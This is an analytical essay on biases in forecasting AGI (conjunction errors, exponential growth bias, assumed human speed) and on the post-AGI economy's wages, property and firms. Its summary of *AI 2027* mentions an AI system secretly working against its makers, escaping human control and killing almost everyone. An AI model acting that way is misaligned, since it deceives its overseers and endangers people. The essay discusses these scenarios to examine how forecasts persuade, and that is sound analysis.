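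According to Yudkowsky, people rarely believe the films. Those who saw *The Terminator* didn't hide in shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when he brings up very capable AI, they object that it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that had happened in another country. He caught himself doing this too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't make people much smarter, he replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character didn't exist.

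He thinks the greater harm comes before anyone estimates a probability. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very specific possibility out of an enormous number without evidence for it. The question also leads people to think about a war between humans and machines instead of the many different kinds of artificial mind that are possible.

Yudkowsky's evidence is conversations he has had, so it can't show how often people reason this way. His argument still leaves fiction some uses. He allows that a novelist's choice can be some evidence of what the novelist expects, though the novelist may have made it for other reasons. A story can also contain an argument, such as Asimov's reasoning from cars to suburbs, that readers can assess separately without treating the story as a record of events.

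### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 as its AI systems take over more and more AI research. China steals one of the models. The public then learns from a leaked memo that the newest system may be working against its makers, and a small committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee presses on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and people keep control.

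AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess, but does not claim that events would probably go exactly this way. It compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. They could therefore choose 2027 for the story and still believe that AGI would probably arrive after it, which a reader who knows only the title could easily miss.

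Readers know the story's most vivid events, such as the stolen secrets, the leak to the press and the tense vote, from the news and from thrillers. The experiments on motives suggest that these events would make the story more convincing. Most of the argument depends on the less familiar part, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. That part is defended separately in long technical supplements.

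*AI 2027* is often criticized as a long chain of assumptions that is improbable as a whole, even if each link is plausible. This is certainly true of the exact story, but whether it weakens the warning depends on how many of the links the warning needs. AI systems could still automate AI research and escape human control even if the committee never meets and nobody steals a model. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given those before it, and its main conclusion needs only three of them, each still 80% likely. The story has an 11% chance of coming true, but the conclusion has a chance of about 51%, and more if it could also come about in other ways. To weaken the warning, a critic has to show that the steps it needs are themselves doubtful.

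We know very little about how AI scenarios affect readers' estimates. The only experiment found so far is a pilot with 42 members of an online chat group interested in rationality and AI. About half of them first read a short scenario that asked them to imagine being the president of the United States and learning that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. Their advisers recommended an immediate attack, and 38% of these readers authorised it. All the participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates, on average, for all four. For instance, they put the chance of moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project at 20%, compared with 13% in the other group.

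A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence from so few people. The scenario also described a crisis, while the questions were about cooperation, so the result doesn't show that people overestimate events they have just read about. Readers may have concluded that a frightening crisis would push governments to cooperate. To test the effect of detail, researchers could give one group a statement alone, such as "AI systems will escape human control by 2035", and give another group the same statement at the end of a story.

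### When more detail should persuade

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many of these errors come from the way researchers ask the question. His main target was Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, about a woman called Linda who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that 85% of people who saw just two options thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The error largely disappears when researchers instead ask how many of 100 people who fit the description are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

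Tversky and Kahneman had found the same effect. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% when students also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 with a version of the Linda problem about 1,000 women. Most students who saw both categories (64%) now followed the rule. But when separate groups each saw only one category, those estimating feminist bank tellers still gave higher numbers than those estimating bank tellers. Gigerenzer answered that no individual had been inconsistent. Collins sides with Kahneman and Tversky on this point. The separate groups are the better comparison for readers of scenarios, because counting cases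 only helps people notice that one category lies inside another when they can see both.

Gigerenzer also doubts that a single event, such as the arrival of AGI, has a probability at all. That objection doesn't apply to a betting game that Tversky and Kahneman ran with a die, which can be rolled repeatedly. They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front, so it could never turn up unless the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it looked more like what a mostly green die would produce.

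A better defence of detailed scenarios is that a detail can carry information. Most people would be unsure whether 8,051 can be divided by any whole number except 1 and itself. If asked instead whether 8,051 equals 83 times 97, they can check and be certain. The second claim is more specific, but someone who sees only that claim is right to be more confident than someone who sees only the first. Similarly, an analyst in Istanbul may not have thought of Poland, and reading the longer question may have alerted them to a route to a diplomatic break that deserved some weight.

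This reply only partly excuses the analysts. Anyone who learns of a new route to an outcome should raise their estimate for the outcome to at least their estimate for that route. If the longer question taught the second group something true, the first group's estimate was too low. The gap between 0.14% and 0.47% shows that at least one group was wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which, so the detailed version may have brought people closer to a sensible answer.

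Readers can therefore ask whether a detail gives them a reason to expect the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the name OpenBrain makes the story easier to follow but gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. The claim that AI systems will speed up AI research does, if true. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

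### Multiplying too many low numbers

Critics who know the conjunction rule can make the opposite mistake. They divide an outcome into many stages, give each a moderate probability, multiply the probabilities and conclude that the outcome is very unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won.

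Unlikely things happen, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. The method is still suspect because each number must be the probability of a stage given that all earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the chances at the fourth should be better than even. People find it hard to imagine in advance how their view would change. They are also reluctant to call any stage 98% certain, and small errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If ten steps are really 90% likely each, the chain has a 35% chance of coming true. A critic who gives each step 70% will arrive at about 3%.

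The calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe, so a low probability for the particular one in *AI 2027* doesn't mean that catastrophe is unlikely overall. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by imagining scenarios makes outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing.

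A critic could easily make these mistakes with a chain of reasoning in Bostrom's *Existential Risks*. In an appendix, he uses eleven numbered links to explain how minds that spend time on things we value, such as play, might lose out to minds that only compete. He calls it "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". If a critic gave each link 80%, the chain would have about a 9% chance of being right. But one link only distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted", and another is that human evolution is slow because humans take many years to reproduce. A critic should give links like these a probability at or near 100%, and lower probabilities only to the uncertain ones, such as whether any single authority could ever be strong enough to protect the minds that play.

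## Underestimating fast growth and assuming human speed

A scenario can describe plausible events and still get their timing wrong. The author may expect something that doubles every year to rise by the same amount every year. Or the author may project the growth correctly but assume everything else still moves at the speed of human thought and institutions, so that AI systems do a year's research in a week while society takes as long as ever to respond. Arithmetic can correct the first error, but correcting the second requires knowing why each process takes as long as it does.

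### Straight lines in place of curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage each period, so the increases keep getting larger. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such growth by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000.

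*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the model that fitted people's answers. If the index grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were e^(βb), multiplied by a constant that is usually close to 1. β is the share of the growth exponent that a person takes into account. For most people it was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw graphs. A person with a β of 0.2 and a constant of 1 would predict an index of about 400, which is lower than the 613 they would get by adding the last yearly increase, 93, every year.

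In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) treats this experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the finding no longer depends on it. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) reports that 521 participants extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones.

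In 2009, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied the error outside the laboratory, using an interest-rate question from American household surveys of 1977 and 1983. People who made larger errors on it saved less, had lower net worth and carried more short-term debt relative to their income. This is only a correlation, and the single loan question also tests whether people can do several calculations in a row.

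Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), measured the bias more directly. In their model, a person who invests one dollar for T periods at an interest rate i expects it to become

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

The parameter α measures how accurately the person perceives growth. At α = 1 the second term disappears and the person compounds the interest correctly. At α = 0 the formula becomes 1 + iT, a straight line, because the person forgets that interest earns interest. When α is between 0 and 1, the person acts as if only part of the interest earned further interest.

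Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans to compare the values of financial assets, and paid them for accuracy. They estimated an α for each person, where 0 means treating compound growth as linear and 1 means perceiving it correctly. About a third had an α of 0. The median was 0.6, and 96% scored below 1, although they answered online and could have used a calculator or asked a friend. Neither age nor education made a difference.

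### An example from AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months.

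If that continued for two years, the horizon would double six times and reach 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. But someone who noticed only that the horizon had just risen from six hours to 12 might add six hours for each of the next six periods and expect 48 hours, a little over one working week. An author who expects 48 hours will probably imagine AI as an assistant that needs new instructions every week, while one who expects 768 will imagine it running projects that last months.

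Levy and Tasoff's formula predicts other wrong answers to the same problem. A person with α = 0 adds 12 hours (100% of today's horizon) for each doubling and arrives at 84 hours. A person with the median α of 0.6 partly allows for compounding and arrives at about 230 hours, which is still less than a third of the correct figure.

Nobody can yet check such a forecast very far. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours". A horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months passes that limit in under two months, and the rest of the growth to 768 hours is extrapolation. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that people need to rely on. For 80% success, the horizon in April 2026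 was only 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### What reduces the error

The pandemic prompted researchers to look for ways to reduce the bias. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Students who were told that infections grew by 26% a day gave a median estimate of 15,000 infections after 30 days, but the right answer is about a million. Those who were told the equivalent doubling time, three days, gave a median estimate of 256,000. When asked instead how long infections would take to reach a million, students gave a median answer of 30 days, which is correct, whether they had the growth rate or the doubling time.

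Students who knew about the bias still made large errors, as people did in the experiments on copying. The students weren't allowed to use calculators, though.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, first asked Americans to guess the number of infections on each of the past five days. On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the early days and too low for the last ones, so their estimates were roughly right overall but rose too slowly. In a second study, a three-sentence warning about the error reduced it. In a third, participants were told that infections were doubling every three days and estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who first wrote down four intermediate estimates gave final figures 173% higher than those who estimated only the final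 number.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the last of these studies with 124 German students and found a similar increase of 142%. They suspect that 10–15% of the American participants had clicked at random, which would have pushed the American estimates up. In their own experiment, only the students who received help were told to double the number every three days, so the result partly shows that people do better when given the method.

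Other remedies change how growth looks. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, exponential growth becomes a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues found in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) that people made much more accurate estimates with such a scale. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the numbers, giving students a falling series such as square miles per person instead of a rising one such as people per square mile. The best quarter of the students then predicted correctly. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) reports that showing people more of the rising series doesn't help, and Levy and Tasoff found no benefit from a simple lesson with graphs.

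Scenario writers can apply the most practical of these remedies by stating a doubling time and calculating the value for each period up to the final date, which takes a minute in a spreadsheet. The bias is probably more dangerous when an author never puts a number on the growth and writes only that AI in 2035 is "much better".

### When nobody knows the growth rate

In these experiments, the researchers told people the growth rate, or showed them a series with an obvious one, and asked them to assume that growth would continue. Forecasting AI is different because people disagree about both the rate and how long the growth will last.

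METR's measurements alone support several growth rates. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. After two years, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 130 hours at the slower rate and about 3,500 at the faster one. If it doubled every four months but stopped growing after a year, it would reach only 96 hours. So someone who forecasts 100 hours may not understand compound growth, or may understand it and expect the growth to stop.

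Expecting a slowdown is often sensible, because most growth that looks exponential at first eventually levels off. A virus, for example, runs out of people to infect. Participants may have learned this from experience and applied it to the researchers' questions, where it counted as an error.

To tell bias from disagreement, a researcher could ask forecasters how fast they expect growth to be and when they think it will slow, then check whether their final forecast matches what those answers imply. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 allows a rough version of this test. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. If it instead rose by the same number of hours each month, it would get there about a year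 later. But the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which the horizon was as likely as not to reach eight hours.

Exponential growth bias alone wouldn't produce so late a date, since even someone who extrapolates in a straight line should have said 2028. The median superforecaster, who has an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, did say 2028, while the general public gave 2037. The experts must have had some other reason for their answer, such as expecting progress to slow. This test is rough because each median comes from a separate question, and the person in the middle on one may not be in the middle on the other.

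### A century in a decade

An author who gets the growth of AI right still has to decide what else speeds up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), ask readers to imagine all the discoveries from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a similar idea the "compressed 21st century".) In this scenario, people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that with only 24 hours to decide, the US side would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

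MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI, to have effects on this scale. They estimate that on current trends the research effort of all AI systems together would be growing about 25-fold a year by the time it matched that of human scientists. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. But extra researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, since they partly duplicate one another's work and the easiest discoveries come first. A model from the economics of growth allows for both effects:

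growth rate of technology = k × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and k is a constant. Because S is raised to the power of 0.75, a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. The negative power on A means that progress gets harder as technology advances. On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative estimate is that effort grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which would bring more than 300 years of progress.

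The model leaves out laboratories, equipment and experiments. To allow for these, the paper raises the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which its conservative estimate still easily exceeds. It concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

In a footnote, however, they try a less favourable model, in which AI researchers quickly finish everything that can be done in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. In this model, the same ten-million-fold increase speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder, and they accept that the case is no longer clear. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments, which is difficult to measure while people do both.

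AI researchers were divided about this before the paper appeared. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at every task) and an 80% chance within thirty years. These medians had not changed since 2016.

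### What would speed up and what would not

MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people would still think, talk and learn at their old speed even as other things sped up, so the same history would not simply happen faster. They compare the result to living through the last century at its real pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Work that is mostly reasoning or simulation could speed up most, including mathematics, computer science and some of biology. Other work depends on slower physical steps. Particle physicists need accelerators, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. A new power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that average progress can be very fast even if some fields barely move. AI could also choose experiments more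 carefully, run many of them at once and get more out of old data. These methods reduce the number of slow steps a project needs, but they can't shorten a step such as following a patient for five years.

Some delays exist because people have to be informed, heard or persuaded. After the trial results for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine came out, the American drug regulator took almost a month to hold a key meeting, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Elections, courts and schools also run on their own schedules. If technology moved ten times faster, a president's four-year term would span forty years of technological change at today's pace, and a two-year lawsuit would span twenty. By the end of a four-year degree, the syllabus set at the start would be forty years out of date by the same measure.

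An author may be right to keep familiar timescales in a post-AGI world, but each needs its own reason. AI could prepare both sides of a lawsuit in an afternoon, but the case could still take two years if people insist on a human judge and time to appeal. A legislature could cut a 15-day notice period to one day, though the public would have less time to read the proposal. AI tutors might teach a degree course in a year, but children would still take eighteen years to grow up. A government might also drop its slow procedures because a rival has done so. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this argument to building permits, because a country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry.

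In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects the social contract to change gradually, yet he also thinks AI could do a decade's worth of AI research in a month. At that rate, a four-year presidential term would contain 480 years of AI research at today's pace. Society might still change gradually if most of those discoveries took a long time to reach ordinary life, but Altman doesn't explain why they would.

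Many economists expect something to limit how much AI speeds up economic growth. In a 2026 survey reported by InvestmentNews in *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, economists were confident that AI would become very capable, but their median forecast for American economic growth was only 2.5% a year through 2030. They cited electrification, the car and the personal computer as precedents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that people and organisations will limit how fast AI spreads. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) analysed the same survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Teaching these experts about exponential growth would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement.

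The slow spread of earlier technologies such as electrification is a relevant precedent as long as people have to install the new technology, learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. It is less relevant if AI systems can do these things themselves. A scenario set in 2028 can reasonably assume the pace of electrification, but one that assumes the same pace well after AGI needs a reason why people would still be doing this work.

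### Telling people a date

If people imagine a slow future only because nobody has told them that change may be close, an early forecast should change their expectations. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The year given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were and rated several policies.

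The forecast date made little difference. UC Merced, Menon's university, reports in *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that some people who read about rapid AI development expected automation somewhat sooner but barely changed their views of when jobs would be lost. Taken together, the three forecasts made people a little more concerned about unemployment, but none changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

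The university's account says at one point that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, but Menon and Zhang's summary says they generally did not. The account also reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable than 2026.

Exponential growth bias can't explain these results, because respondents didn't have to extrapolate. They may not have believed the forecast, or they may have believed it but still assumed that employers would take many years to replace them. The second would be an assumption of human speed, whether justified or not. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't test how credible people found the experts. It also gave people only a short text with a date. A scenario that followed one nurse or software engineer through the years before and after that date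 might have more effect, but Menon and Zhang did not test one.

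## Money, wages, firms and states in depicted post-AGI economies

Writers who describe the economy after AGI generally keep several present-day institutions, but they defend some of them much better than others. Four depictions show the difference. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects people to go on having jobs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds an economic model in which computers can do all valuable work. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who will own the machines. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. (Philip Trammell is an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the last essay and co-wrote the one before it, is a podcaster.)

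| Depiction | Money | Wages | Firms | Private property | Nation-states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (essay) | Implied | Jobs kept, because people care about people | Not discussed | Not discussed | Implied, with little reason |
| Restrepo (economic model) | Prices assumed | Kept, and worked out from the cost of computing | Competitive markets assumed | Assumed | Outside the model |
| Trammell and Patel (essay) | Assumed | Shrink to almost none of total income, with an argument | Kept, with an argument that more will stay private | Kept, to spread power | Kept, with an argument that democracy could survive |
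| Patel (essay) | Kept, because profit and loss test a firm's plans | None inside the firm | Kept, with an argument | Shareholders assumed | A regulator assumed |

Wages get the most argument and are also what AGI most obviously threatens. Private property remains in three of the four depictions, but only Trammell and Patel explain why anyone would want to keep it.

Familiar institutions also appear in small details. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* quotes the "rapid" scenario from the 2026 survey of economists, in which AI can write a book of Pulitzer quality and then negotiate the book contract. Publishers pay for manuscripts because good ones are scarce and take months to write. The scenario still includes a book contract, even though neither reason applies in it any longer.

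### What economic models hold fixed

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2026 that most economic writing about AGI lets quantities such as output and pay change but assumes that the economy keeps its present structure. A model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and that the real work is choosing what to include and what to leave out. Some assumptions are so basic that most papers never state them.

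One familiar assumption is that only humans consume. In standard economics, a firm's profits matter because they eventually reach people, who spend them on things they want. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, they would spend too, and their spending should probably count as consumption. Output could then grow quickly while a rising share of it was of no use to any person.

Economists also usually assume that people's preferences are fairly stable and self-interested. Kulveit compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. She has preferences, but her parents can change many of them, sometimes just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. Because children are easy to influence, the law protects them from some kinds of persuasion. Adults might need similar protection from AI, in which case an economics that starts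 from free choice would describe them no better than it now describes children under ten.

Property rights are a third assumption. Owning something often means that a state or a company lists you as the owner in a database, and that the state will use force if someone ignores that record. An economist who assumes secure property is therefore also making assumptions about who governs and whether they want to protect owners.

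Models of competition also need separate, countable buyers and sellers. Each person has one body, but AI systems can be copied or merged. If a thousand copies of one system bid against each other in an auction, it isn't clear whether there are a thousand bidders or one.

Economists divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. A farmer can buy any number of tractors, but a tractor makes few decisions and can't learn another job. A farm worker can make decisions and learn other jobs, but nobody can own or copy him. An AI system might learn and make decisions like a worker, yet people could buy and copy it like a tractor. The division has failed before, when slaveholders counted people as property.

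Kulveit considers an analysis that ignores ten questions, any of which could reverse its conclusion. If the usual answer to each has a 60% chance of being right, the analysis holds in only 0.6% of cases (0.6¹⁰). This figure is probably too low, as with other long chains of multiplied probabilities, because the calculation treats the answers as independent. Firms, for example, are more likely to survive in a world where states still enforce property.

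He accepts simple models that hold most things fixed, as long as the author says clearly where the model applies. But he complains that summaries and social media posts then present the paper's conclusion as a forecast and leave out the caveats.

### Why trade doesn't guarantee a living wage

Kulveit's clearest example is comparative advantage, the principle economists often use to argue that people will still have work. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The same applies to people and machines.

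Suppose an AI worker can draft 20 contracts or answer 200 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 40 letters. The AI is better at both, but the person has the comparative advantage in letters, because the person gives up only a fortieth of a contract to answer each one, while the AI gives up a tenth.

If there is only one AI worker, the person's help is valuable. Forty letters would take the AI 12 minutes, enough time to draft four contracts. If a contract sells for $50, the employer gains up to $200 from each hour the person spends on letters.

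Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour. The employer no longer has to take the AI away from its contracts, because a second copy can answer the 40 letters for 20 cents. Nobody will pay the person more than 20 cents an hour. The person still has the comparative advantage in letters, but Ricardo's principle guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade, as they would at a wage of 15 cents. If handing over the letters and checking the replies costs the employer another 20 cents, even this job disappears. Kulveit points out that five-year-olds, with rare exceptions, are unemployable in a modern economy, although the principle applies to them too.

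But the 20 cents would buy more than it seems. Competition between copies would push the price of a contract down to about five cents, so an hour of writing letters would buy four contracts, while an hour of drafting used to produce one. The person could buy more of anything AI can make cheaply. Food, housing and anything else that needs land, energy or materials could be harder to afford, because the owners of data centres and robot factories may be bidding for the same resources.

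Restrepo reaches both results in a general model. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replicate each kind of human work, including physical work done through machines, and that total computing power grows without limit. He then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, is valuable but does not have to. The economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, and the wage of a person who competes with AI settles at

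wage = A × C

Here C is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work the person can do, and A is the output the economy gets from one more unit of computing power. People may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, but they earn less than this formula gives. If they earned more, employers would automate the work.

AI would eventually work on every bottleneck, rather than specialising in some and leaving the others to people, as someone who relies on Ricardo might expect. The AI's part of the work would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size, so the economy would run short of whatever people made until it became profitable to have AI make that too. Restrepo borrows Amodei's picture of AGI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", with which the rest of us trade. Trade theory allows for this outcome, since a country that is much larger than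 its partner may make both goods and set their relative price.

Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income tends towards zero. This could take many years. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity, and computing power that doubled every year would take about 16 years to catch up. Cunningham assumes, more generously, that each advanced AI chip can do one person's work. He starts with 100 million such chips in 2030 and doubles the number every year, so AI workers outnumber humanity within seven years. Under the same theory, then, the economy of 2037 could still depend heavily on people or barely depend on them at all.

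In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. To prove this, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AGI and producing things in the old way. If they could earn more there than in their new jobs, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because an efficient market already maximizes output. The proof fails if workers in the zone also need land or other limited resources, because they must outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and he adds that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. Workers who own no land could still be worse off.

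Altman hopes that people will want other people to do certain jobs. There is some evidence for this, since artists still pay live models although photographs cost almost nothing. But Cunningham points out that for 200 years people have mostly done the opposite, replacing the local tailor with a catalogue and the local musician with recordings. Restrepo asks whether a parent would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. A preference for people can support some wages, but people have repeatedly given it up when the alternative was much cheaper or better.

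### Who owns the machines

One of Kulveit's readers objected that he gives no clear example of a model whose conclusion fails without one of its assumptions. Models that predict explosive growth or a shrinking labour share of income don't seem to need human consumers or stable preferences. Restrepo's main result supports the objection, since labour's share falls towards zero whether people, governments or AI systems own the computers.

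Kulveit replied by naming two works, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Trammell and Patel's essay. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred. These were impressions, and for the detailed criticism he referred the reader to analyses by an AI model. (Another reader thought that comparative advantage already was an example, but that Kulveit should have spelled out what followed from it.)

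The objection is right about only some conclusions. The size of the economy and the small share that goes to wages may not depend much on property law. But who receives the rest, which is the subject of Trammell and Patel's essay, depends on it almost entirely.

The best historical evidence for continuity is that the owners of capital in developed countries have received between 20% and 40% of national income, and workers most of the rest, throughout the arrival of steam power, electricity and computers. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of these shares one of the best-established facts in economic statistics. People have often expected automation to shift most of workers' income to the owners of capital, and so far they have been wrong.

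But Trammell and Patel's explanation of why the share was stable limits what we can infer about AGI from the record. Until now, machines have needed workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers become plentiful, each one earns less and workers earn more. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view of the American economy. Once robots can hold the hammers, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns them.

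Private property, by contrast, doesn't depend on machines needing workers. Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and society, argues that capital will matter more than ever after AGI. Even great abundance is finite, so somebody must decide who gets what. If many separate parties trade, prices are a good way to decide this, whether or not a human sees them.

Laine also thinks money will buy results more easily than it does now. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. Laine thinks this is because talented people are hard to identify and often care about things other than money. (One of his readers denies that SpaceX ever had less money, which weakens the example.) With AGI, anyone who can pay for the computing power could run as many copies of a brilliant AI engineer as they liked, so newcomers would lose their main advantage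 over the rich.

History gives this view some support. Laine cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. If the transition to AGI is peaceful, then, the people who own most at the start will probably still own most afterwards. But it may not be peaceful, because a technology that removes most people's income could cause a revolution or a war.

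People have owned things for millennia, but what they can own, and how completely, has changed a great deal. Many Western countries once let landowners tie an estate to their heirs for generations, and most of them abolished this one to two centuries ago. They also abolished the ownership of human beings.

Trammell and Patel question whether a fully automated economy would need private ownership of capital. They suggest that a state could own all the capital without centrally planning production, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete and respond to prices. Citizens would receive an income and choose what to buy. The main reason to keep private owners would be political, since spreading capital among many people also spreads power.

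Keeping a familiar institution, such as private property, can also lead to an unfamiliar result. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If property stays as it is and almost all income comes from capital, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95, or keep rising if the rich save more and earn higher returns. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to building computers or robots.

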